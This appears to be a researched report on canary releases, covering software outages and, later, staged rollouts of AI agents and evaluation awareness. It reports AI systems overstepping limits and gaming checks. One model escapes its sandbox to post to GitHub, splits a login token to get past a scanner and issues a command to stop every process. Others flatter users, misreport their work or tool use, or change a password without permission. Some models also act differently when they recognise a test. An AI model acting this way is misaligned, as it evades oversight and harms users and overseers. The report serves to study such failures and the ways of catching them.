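A sequential test also needs a rule for stopping when there is no fault, or it could run forever. In Lindon and colleagues' method, the developer chooses the smallest difference that would matter, and the canary passes once the test can rule out a difference that large. If an agent has few tasks, the observation window may end before the test finds a fault or rules one out. Bhardwaj calls this result "inconclusive", and the pass rule should specify in advance what happens then. If the change is a small improvement in wording, the company might keep the canary at its current size and collect more data. If the new version can send payments, the company should return to the old version until a paired test or a review of individual tasks settles the question.

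## What canaries have caught and missed in software deployment

Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimated in 2019 that canary releases could prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Davidovich and Chamley (2019) give the figure in *Canary analysis* without explaining how Waze arrived at it. Waze was still testing its automated canary at the time, and Google, which published the article, had helped build the release tool it recommends. The estimate is therefore an informed guess. Other companies could get a very different number, because canaries can only prevent incidents caused by changes.

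Bad releases once caused well over 75% of outages at CloudKitchens, whose software processes food orders. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen describe an early safeguard that sent each release to three regions, an hour apart. Engineers could stop a bad release after the first region if they compared results during the pause, but many faults reached the third region before anyone noticed them.

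CloudKitchens then built an automated canary, which blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. It blocked 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by 28%, so blocks per canary release rose by about 42% (1.82 ÷ 1.28). Dauginis and Chen credit better checks, though worse code or more false alarms would also raise that number. The company tracks its false alarms, but Dauginis and Chen don't publish the rate and write only that "many" of the blocked releases could have affected users.

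Microsoft has published better measurements. Its cloud service, Azure, gets more than 300 releases a day, so a crash could come from any of several recent changes or from a broken disk. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of the same name that compares when and where faults appear with when and where each change was made. If machines start crashing soon after a driver update, and machines without the update keep working, Gandalf stops the update. A fast check covers the hour before and after each change and gives an answer in about five minutes. A slower check looks for delayed faults over 30 days.

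Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software on the machines that run customers' programs, and 92.4% of its alarms for that software were correct. It stopped 99.2% of the suspicious releases in test, canary or pilot environments, before they reached general production. Li and colleagues also report 100% recall. Recall usually means the share of all faults that a test finds, but here 100% means only that no bad release caused a serious outage, so Gandalf may have missed smaller faults.

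For the services that manage those machines, Li and colleagues report that Gandalf had 99.8% recall, but their counts suggest 94.9%. Gandalf raised 39 alarms during more than 1,200 releases. Two were false, and it missed two real faults, so it found 37 of 39. The 99.8% appears to be the share of all releases in which it missed nothing (1 − 2/1,200). With only 39 faults, the true detection rate could be between about 83% and 99%. Gandalf missed one fault because the logs were incomplete, and the other because the faulty program reported a general timeout instead of a specific error.

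Almost all of Gandalf's evaluators work at Microsoft, and they did not compare outages with and without it. Their case studies are still useful because they show how people respond to its decisions. When Gandalf stopped one update in the canary regions, the team responsible said the failures were unrelated to the update and got the release manager to override the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot regions. The team then investigated properly, found a fault in its own code and released a fix before customers in those regions complained.

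### Four outages despite staged releases

Four large outages in 2025 hit companies that already released their software in stages. The outages were at Cloudflare and Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which carry traffic between websites and their visitors, and at Google Cloud, which rents out computing services.

| Outage | What went out in stages | What went out at once | Time to spread | Duration |
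|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June | New code, two weeks earlier | A policy with blank fields | Seconds | About 3 hours, longer for some services |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October | A customer configuration, which passed every check | Nothing | About 5–10 minutes | Over 8 hours |
| Cloudflare, 18 November | A change to database permissions | A data file built from that database | Seconds | About 3 hours for most traffic, under 6 in total |
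| Cloudflare, 5 December | A security fix | A setting that turned off a test tool | Seconds | 25 minutes |

In all four cases, the trigger was a setting or data, not new code. Companies often let these changes spread faster than code because customers expect a new setting to work immediately. A company that stages its code but edits an agent's prompt directly on the live system has the same gap in its testing.

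### Changes that skipped the stages

Cloudflare scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model uses a file of traits, which a database query rebuilds every five minutes. On 18 November, engineers were gradually changing the database's permissions. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the change gave the query access to a second copy of the same columns, so the file listed many traits twice. The file then exceeded a fixed limit of 200 traits, and the software that handles web traffic crashed when it loaded the file.

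The permission change rolled out gradually, but each new file went to the whole network. A canary on the database servers alone would probably have passed, because the database answered the query correctly and the harm appeared in another system that used the answer.

The gradual change made the outage harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially since Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. Almost three hours after the first errors, they stopped the bad files and replaced them with an older one.

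Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a serious flaw in React, popular software for building websites. The fix required a larger memory buffer, which engineers released in stages. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal test tool could not handle the new size. They didn't need the tool, so they turned it off through a system that changes settings on every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), this exposed a bug that had been in its older traffic software for years. Websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors until engineers reversed the change.

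People can also bypass stages that work. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes a smaller outage on 9 October, three weeks before the one in the table. The protection system had blocked a faulty configuration at the canary sites. Engineers then cleaned up the blocked data by hand in a way that bypassed the checks, and the faulty configuration spread. It affected about 6% of availability in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft has since required cleanup work to pass through the same stages as any other change.

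Cloudflare's engineers already released software to employees first, then to free customers, then to everyone else. Cloudflare admitted in *Code Orange* (2025), its plan following the two outages, that it had not done the same with settings. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the planned work is complete. A new tool, Snapstone, bundles settings into packages and releases them gradually, with automatic rollback. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Cloudflare's own prediction, which is plausible, is that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

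### Code that nothing triggered

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check the permissions and quotas of incoming requests. Cyber Security News reports that engineers released code for additional quota checks on 29 May 2025. The release went region by region, but the faulty part of the code never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it, according to Google's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025).

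That change came on 12 June, when an automatic update added a policy with blank fields. Google copied the policy to every region within seconds because it manages quotas worldwide. The staged rollout had ended by then, so every region had the faulty code. When Service Control read the blank fields, it ran that code and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

Engineers restored service by bypassing the quota check. TheNote's *RESOLVED*, a copy of Google's status summary, reports that most regions recovered in under two hours. One large region took longer because its database was overloaded. Companies that depended on Google could do little in the meantime. GitLab, which hosts other companies' code, was disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025).

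According to Google's report, the new code had no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on released code for a few projects at a time. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google's claim that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging. But a flag would have helped only if a policy with blank fields had arrived while few projects were using the new code. If engineers had turned it on everywhere by early June, the outage would still have happened.

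A canary's report should therefore show how often the new code ran. If it didn't run, engineers can trigger it in a test environment with normal, incomplete and malformed data.

### A crash after the checks had passed

When a customer of Azure Front Door changes a setting, Microsoft's software translates the change into a configuration file for servers around the world. The file goes out in stages, starting with a few canary sites, and errors and delays must stay within strict limits at each stage.

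On 29 October, a series of changes handled by two versions of the translation software produced a faulty configuration. Tiwari and colleagues explain that it passed every stage because the servers loaded it normally and kept serving traffic. Later, the main process on each server tried to clear old configurations from memory and crashed because of a bug in how it counted each configuration's remaining uses. This also crashed the rest of the server's traffic software. By then the faulty configuration was on servers worldwide.

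Because the faulty configuration passed the checks, it also replaced the "last known good" copy that Front Door keeps for automatic rollback. After a crash, the servers also had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours. According to Microsoft's status text, reproduced in IsDown's *Information* (2025), customers had problems from 15:45 UTC until 00:05 the next day. InfoQ (2025) lists Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live among the affected services.

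Microsoft stopped accepting configuration changes from customers until 5 November while it added safeguards. It added stages and lengthened the observation windows, so a worldwide change took about 45 minutes instead of 5 to 10. It also made the servers finish all processing, including cleanup, before reporting success. Tiwari and colleagues say that a fault of this kind now shows within ten seconds at each stage. Waiting for the processing to finish seems a better remedy than lengthening the windows, because engineers don't have to guess how long a delayed step might take.

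Microsoft also planned to add a process called the Food Taster to every server in January 2026. It serves no customers and loads each new configuration first, which is in effect a sandboxed first run. If it crashes, the server rejects the configuration and keeps the old one.

Engineers can't always make a delayed fault appear early. Gandalf caught an update to Azure's network software that caused crashes 24 to 72 hours after it arrived. The update had installed a new driver without the matching firmware on one type of hardware. A canary with a one-day window would have passed it. Gandalf keeps monitoring changes after the first checks, so it traced the crashes to this update even though many others had arrived in the meantime.

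### What a small slice can't show

Some faults appear only when a change reaches most of the system. Suppose a service sends 1,000 queries a second to a database that can handle 2,000, and a new version needs three times as many queries for the same work. With 5% of traffic on the new version, the total rises to 1,100 and nothing slows down. At 50% the total reaches the database's limit, and at 100% it would be 3,000. Engineers can detect this early by measuring queries per request, which triples in the canary from the start.

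Two Azure outages in September 2026 involved sudden load. One began on 30 September, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), after Microsoft had temporarily paused updates to its network gateways. When the pause expired, many updates resumed within a short time. The gateways restarted and requested their settings from a shared service, which an earlier change had made slower. The service could not keep up, and customers in 33 regions had intermittent failures over nearly six hours. Microsoft had designed the updates to go out gradually but had not applied that rule to a backlog of paused updates.

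The day before, a release in Sweden had emptied a service's caches during the busiest hours. Requests that the caches normally answered went to another system, raising its traffic to about 20 times the usual level. Health checks then restarted servers that could not reach their database, which left fewer servers to do the work. Engineers identified the release as the source of the traffic only after the service had recovered. A canary of the new code under light traffic might have passed, since much of the harm came from the timing of the release.

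**Damage can outlast a rollback.** A faulty update on Azure once deleted an important folder without causing any immediate errors. The errors began when a customer's later update tried to use the folder, and Gandalf flagged the later update as the cause. Rolling back the later update would not have restored the folder. Recovery can also create new load. In November, after Cloudflare's engineers restored the good file, a backlog of login attempts slowed the company's dashboard for most of an hour.

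Small slices also miss unusual users and equipment. One update to Azure's disk management service passed every early stage but failed in a region in southern France, where it clashed with another program. Gandalf was still monitoring the rollout, so the fault affected only three customer subscriptions. Cloudflare describes a change to its public address lookup service, 1.1.1.1, that altered the order of records in its replies. Most programs apparently ignored the order, but some could no longer find websites. Engineers can reduce this risk by including every type of hardware, region and client in the early stages, not only a random sample.

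A canary may also cause harm that no metric records. During Cloudflare's November outage, customers on the older traffic software saw no errors, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots turned away real people. Counting only error pages would not have revealed this problem.

Dauginis and Chen describe two problems that a canary can miss, both from the design of CloudKitchens' canary. If a release accidentally deletes a function, the canary has no data for that function to compare with the control group's. If a release changes the format of shared data so that only the new version can read it, the control group, which runs the old version, starts to fail and the canary looks healthier by comparison. CloudKitchens now also tracks complete operations across several services, so it can detect when fewer orders succeed.

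Tracking orders would not reveal a data leak, though. A page that shows one customer's address to another can still load quickly, return a success code and lead to a completed order. Engineers need a separate check, such as creating fictional customers and searching the canary's replies to everyone else for those customers' details.

### The cost of going slowly

Microsoft takes two to three weeks to release new Front Door code everywhere. Across Azure, more than 20% of the rollouts that Li and colleagues studied took over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. If a release fixes a fault, the last customers to receive it still have the fault until the rollout reaches them.

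A slow rollout also leaves two versions running together, which can cause failures that neither would cause alone. Front Door's October outage involved configuration changes across two versions, and at Cloudflare, engineers looked for an attacker because of a half-updated database. Engineers should therefore test the versions together before the rollout, including the order in which the versions might handle the same customer's changes. Microsoft has begun to add such tests.

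False alarms add to the delay. CloudKitchens' first canary rolled back a release if any check failed, which frustrated engineers because many of the checks were unreliable. The company now sorts checks into three levels. A failed "critical" check triggers an immediate rollback, a failed "warn" check alerts an engineer, and a failed "debug" check only leaves a record. Engineers promote a check to a higher level after it has performed well. Davidovich and Chamley suggest finding unreliable checks by running a canary with the same version in both groups, since any difference it reports must be a false alarm.

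The volume of changes may grow as AI tools write more code. Dauginis and Chen report no decline in code quality at CloudKitchens so far, which they attribute to careful human review, but they expect companies to need safeguards that take less work. Microsoft did not mention AI-written code as a cause in its September reviews, nor did Cloudflare in its accounts of its two outages. Cloudflare uses AI to check each code change before release against rules that engineers wrote after past incidents, including a ban on the programming shortcut that crashed its servers in November.

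Google advises waiting for one canary to finish before starting the next, but this also gets harder as the number of changes grows. Cloudflare started more than 50 rollouts of one system in a single week, and they often overlapped. To limit the harm, it runs separate copies of the system for different groups of customers and updates the free customers' copy first. This avoids delaying everyone, but it puts more of the risk on free customers.

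### Urgent fixes

Security fixes are the hardest case for canary releases, because attackers can exploit a flaw before the fix is installed. In early 2018, Microsoft had to protect millions of Azure machines from Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. Engineers released the fix quickly but kept Gandalf, Microsoft's system for monitoring rollouts, running. They set it to miss as few faults as possible, accepted more false alarms, and assigned enough people to investigate them.

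Some security updates can wait for a staged release. Microsoft issues new lists of attack patterns for Front Door every day, and it still releases them in several stages with more than 12 hours of observation. Cloudflare used to send comparable data everywhere in seconds. After its outages, it concluded that instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

Even a short canary stage can catch a severe fault. Li and colleagues found that most catastrophic faults on Azure appeared within an hour of a change. Cloudflare's alarms detected the December fault within three minutes. If engineers had first turned off the test tool on a few servers running the older software and waited ten minutes, they would probably have seen the errors. Waiting wouldn't have delayed the security fix, which didn't depend on that change.

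Cloudflare's engineers turned off the tool with the company's killswitch, an emergency measure they had often used to disable faulty rules during incidents. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule of this type. Operators should therefore test their emergency switches on every kind of change they might need to stop.

They also need to reach those switches during an outage. In both of Cloudflare's outages, its security systems kept some engineers from using the tools they needed for the repair. The company has since created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

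## Canarying a new version of an agent

Three of the four outages of 2025 started with a setting or a data file that skipped the stages new code had to pass. An agent has even more such settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes. On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning the agent does before it acts. On 26 March, they released a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning from its history. On 16 April, they added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words, and the agent wrote worse code.

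None of these changes altered the model. A company that tracked its releases by model name would have had no record of the March changes, and might have blamed the effects of the April change on Claude Opus 4.7, a model released the same day.

### What counts as one release

One release of an agent should therefore include everything that shapes its actions, under a single version number:

- the model and its settings, such as how much it reasons
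- the prompts
- the tool definitions, which tell the model what it can call and in what format
- the permissions, including any that are on by default
- the memory, meaning the format of the agent's saved notes and the rules for what it keeps

The release should also include the software that assembles these pieces, since it contained the bug of 26 March. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compared the exact text that reached the model across several months of versions. The team found two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, and could establish that they were harmless only because it could reconstruct what each version had sent.

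Engineers also need to test changes together. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but Anthropic found that the 100-word limit caused one in combination with other prompt changes. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop. A canary can test all the changes together, and if it fails, engineers can test them separately in a sandbox.

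An agent's memory is the hardest part to roll back. Suppose a new version of a refund agent saves a note that a certain customer never needs a receipt. If the company returns to the old version, the note remains and the old version will act on it. As with database records, labeling each note with the version that wrote it lets engineers find and remove the canary's notes.

### Assigning whole tasks or users

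An agent calls its model many times during a task, and each call depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a task takes 40 model calls and a router randomly sends 5% of calls to the new version. Then 87% of tasks will include at least one call to the new version (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), and almost none will run on it from start to finish. A fault in the new version could reach nearly every user, yet the company would have no complete tasks from that version to compare with those from the old one.

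Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing fault that spread in a similar way. In the worst hour, the fault sent 16% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the fault lasted had at least one message go there.

The company should therefore assign each task to a single version. If the agent remembers things between tasks, the company should assign each user to one version, and if colleagues share the agent's memory, each team. The drawback is that the same people encounter every fault in the new version. Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people had much worse service than average. Users in a canary should be able to switch back to the old version.

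The canary also needs long and interrupted tasks. The bug of 26 March appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a canary of short, uninterrupted tasks would have missed it no matter how many it ran.

Eclipse LMOS's *Agent Lifecycle Management*, guidance for an open-source agent platform, suggests releasing a new version to one channel or customer group first, such as web chat before the telephone line. This keeps each conversation on one version, but web users aren't a random sample of customers, and their chats provide little evidence of how well the agent handles speech.

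### Measures that reveal worse decisions

An agent can respond quickly, return no errors and still choose the wrong action. Anthropic reduced delays by lowering the default amount of reasoning, which would have looked like an improvement in a canary release judged by response times. Users did not consider it an improvement, and Anthropic reversed the change after five weeks.

The Codex team faced the same gap in autumn 2025. Users said Codex had got worse, but the main product metrics showed no sign of it, and response times had even improved. In some of the sessions users reported, the agent was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

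More useful measures follow the task and its effects:

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | Compare the stored data with the approved outcome | A correct result can hide a risky route |
| Blocked actions | Count refusals in the log of the program that checks permissions | The count also falls if the agent gets around the check |
| Reversed actions | Search later records for changes that restore an earlier value | Reversals may come weeks later |
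| Human corrections | Count edits, rejected proposals and interruptions | The count also falls if people stop looking |
| Unrequested changes | Remove the approved changes from the list of all changes | Effects outside the log don't appear |
| Cost per task | Divide all spending, including failed attempts, by the tasks completed correctly | An agent can save money by checking less |

Measuring only the outcome can miss risks the agent took along the way. When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. The file usually ended up correct, but it was lost if somebody interrupted the agent between those two steps. Finding out how often the agent took that risk would require a log of every change.

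Tracking cost can reveal faults that look like other problems. The 26 March bug also stopped the agent from reusing cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A canary that tracked cost per task might have revealed a problem before anyone could prove that the answers were worse.

Much of this data is already in the agent's session logs. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, working independently of Anthropic, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. User reports add information that the logs lack, especially if engineers can trace them. The Codex team linked each report to the exact hardware that handled the conversation and began sorting more than 100 reports a day. Separate tests of each hardware type showed that some older machines performed slightly worse, and the team removed them.

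### Shadow runs when the agent writes

In a shadow run, the company discards the new version's outputs. This works well for a search engine, where each request ends with one answer, but it causes problems for an agent as soon as the agent makes its first write.

Suppose a shadow version handles invoice 4711 alongside the live version. The shadow version's command to mark the invoice as paid must not reach the database. If the software returns a success message anyway, the shadow version may reread the invoice, see that it is still pending and send the command again. If the live version has already marked the invoice, the shadow version finds nothing to do. It then responds to a situation it would not have met in real use.

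**Replaying recorded results** is the remedy that takes the least effort. When the new version makes the same call as the old one, it receives the same reply. The recording also preserves real failures, such as a brief service outage. But it contains no replies for calls the old version never made, and the company wants to study those differences. If each step has a 2% chance of departing from the recording, only about 36% of 50-step tasks will follow it to the end (0.98⁵⁰).

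**If the shadow version has its own copy** of the files and databases, it can make changes there and read them back later. The copy has to match the data as it was when the original task began. Outside services still need stand-ins, as in any sandbox.

**Comparing only the next proposed action** avoids invented results. The new version receives the real history up to some point and proposes its next step, which nobody carries out. However, it always continues from the old version's work, so the test can't show how its own choices would add up over a task. The two versions may also propose different but equally good steps, and somebody has to judge them.

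### OpenAI's reruns of past conversations

OpenAI has tried the last method on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the final reply and had a newer model write a replacement. A grading model then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, and the researchers compared the rates with those after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

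In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the reruns correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. A typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5.

For GPT-5.4, the method was only about as accurate overall as assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test setup and the live system, which better engineering could reduce. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts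 before looking at the live results, but they had updated the method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not made entirely in advance.

OpenAI also reran about 120,000 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents, using a language model to simulate the tools. The simulator could consult the original run, past tool replies and read-only versions of network services, and run commands on a copy of the project's files from that time. Another model then tried to tell simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator had them.

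Liu and colleagues found that when models simulate tools, a convincing reply can still contain a wrong result. More reassuringly, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often when rerun on its own past tasks as it had in real use. But coding suits this method unusually well, because most of what the agent changes is in files that OpenAI can copy. Tests of an agent that mainly sends emails and payments would depend much more on simulated replies.

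These reruns can't replace a live canary. OpenAI estimates that they can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's release than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. That is another reason to run a control group alongside the canary.

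### GPT-4o in April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI gave a small number of users an updated version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and compared the results, much as in a canary release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that these users seemed to like the new version and that the standard tests generally looked good, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the user data and test results, and released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April.

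By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The model had gone from a small test to all users in about a day, which left very little time to notice a problem.

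The small test measured ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test used some of the same signals as the training. A larger test would probably have produced the same wrong result with more statistical confidence. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it overruled the people who sensed the problem. It has since promised to block releases over problems like this even when the metrics are good.

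A pass rule should limit how much other measures may worsen when one improves. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, made replies shorter and less flattering. The updated model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer than the August model. OpenAI published no comparative figures for flattery, so outsiders can't judge whether the reduction in flattery justified the extra errors.

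### Anthropic in August 2025

Anthropic was already releasing changes to small "canary" groups first when three faults began to degrade Claude's answers. A routing fault appeared on 5 August and affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 25 August, a wrong setting put stray Thai or Chinese characters in some English replies. New code released at about the same time exposed an old bug in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for a particular chip. The bug sometimes removed the model's most likely next word from consideration.

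Anthropic doesn't report any warning from the canary groups. Its evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The compiler bug was especially hard to catch because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Symptoms differed between hardware platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

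In early August, a canary could have found the routing fault in only 1 request in 125. On 29 August, a routine change to how servers share work began sending more requests to the wrong place, and the proportion misrouted peaked two days later at 20 times its original level. Engineers didn't immediately connect the change with the jump in complaints. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the live system, which seems a better answer than a longer canary because the harm came from two changes more than three weeks apart.

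Staff trials failed for a different reason in spring 2026. Many Anthropic employees used a build of Claude Code meant for testing new features rather than the public one. Even in the public build, an unrelated change to how the agent's reasoning was displayed hid the 26 March bug in most sessions. Anthropic has promised to put more staff on the public build. It has also promised to observe changes longer and roll them out gradually if they could make the agent less capable. OpenAI had moved all its staff to the public setup of Codex six months earlier, during its own investigation.

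### OpenAI's long-running model in 2026

Limited internal use worked better when OpenAI tried a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports failures that the company's existing tests had not covered. Earlier models usually stopped when the sandbox blocked them, but this model often kept looking for a way out.

In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, although the public contest it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. After an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its results to GitHub. On another task, a scanner blocked a command because it contained a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them when the command ran. A check that looked at each action separately could have approved every step.

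OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it for the user to examine. It then reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, so OpenAI restored limited access under monitoring. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

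OpenAI doesn't publish how many runs or false alarms there were, and it notes that a rerun may not reproduce the original misbehaviour. It rated everything the safeguards missed as low in severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage only because it timed out, so judging it by its result seems too generous.

Internal use also did not keep the effects inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in record-setting entries. Limiting who can start a task does not prevent it from affecting people outside the company. In August, after OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes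 riskier as they grow more capable.

### Two releases in autumn 2026

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less prone to laziness but worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission. A trial that counted only finished tasks might have favoured it. Comparing the agent's reports with the stored data would expose the dishonesty, and counting unrequested changes would expose some of the overstepping.

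Meta released Muse, an agent that operates apps for consumers, on 8 September. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* reports, citing unnamed people, that Meta did so even though Muse had changed a user's password without permission in a test. The sources say that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, feared losing ground to a rival. Meta disputes this and says it had delayed Muse for months to get it right.

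By November, Muse had more than 10 million downloads, and Meta employees were reporting strange messages from it. According to BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), one employee received bank balances that he said were not his. Another got a reminder about a message in Signal, an encrypted app she did not recall letting Muse read. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, which might explain the reminder. The posts don't establish where the bank balances came from. The default setting shows why permissions should be treated as part of the release, since an agent can reach private messages without any change to its model.

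### Published guidance and its evidence

AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* describes a full release procedure. Each version goes through behavioural tests and a security scan before it reaches users. Teams set limits for task completion, invented facts and the choice of tools, and a version that breaks any of them can't proceed. Weighted routing then sends a chosen share of traffic to the new version, and alarms trigger a return to the old one if quality falls too far. AWS recommends basing the first limits on the current version's results and tightening them over time. It also recommends triggering a rollback on purpose to check that it works before an emergency.

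The procedure doesn't cover reversed actions, human corrections, or how to keep a whole task on one version when traffic is split by weight, so a team would need to fill these gaps. The automatic reversal restores the previous agent but doesn't undo the canary's actions, so the team also needs a list of the canary's refunds and emails and a plan for compensating actions.

AWS claims that staged rollouts and automatic rollback cut the response to a fault from hours to minutes, but it gives no data, and neither does Eclipse LMOS. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports a survey in which 74% of companies had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deployment. That suggests companies use rollback plans, but it doesn't show whether a canary would have caught the problems sooner. The best support for canary releases comes from companies' own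 accounts of their failures, none of which compares similar releases with and without a canary. The case for AWS's procedure therefore rests mostly on experience with ordinary software, and there is much less evidence to guide the choice of measures for agents.

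## When an agent's behaviour in a trial does not carry over

Every trial rests on the assumption that behaviour in a limited setting predicts behaviour outside it. This is usually safe for ordinary software if the data and load are similar, because the software doesn't react to being tested. But an agent's input can include signs that it is in a sandbox, such as a customer called "Test User 3", and the agent may act differently because of them.

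An agent's behaviour in a trial may not carry over to live work because the agent recognises the test, because it mistakes a real system for a test, because the sandbox is not fully isolated from the real system, or because live work contains inputs that the trial lacked.

### How well models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using records of 413 test sessions and 333 sessions of real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Given one random test record and one random real one, Claude Opus 4.6 would score the test record higher about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so about 76% of the time, and guessing would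 give 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

These conditions made recognition easy, because somebody asked the question and the model had a record to study. About three quarters of the test records were chats, many of them short questions and answers, which look less like real work than a copy of a company's database does. However, developers have released several stronger models since Opus 4.6.

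Developers report their own measurements in system cards, which they publish with new models. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

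Anthropic also checked whether the model recognised a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated behaviour audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

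OpenAI's models show the same trend. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Saying "this is a test" and acting differently

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. Counting remarks such as "this looks like a test" is therefore a poor way to estimate how much an agent's behaviour in a trial differs from its behaviour in real use.

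Even the 43% figure doesn't show how behaviour changed, and cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the change. A model that suspects it is being tested might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have accepted, or it might only add a sentence to its answer.

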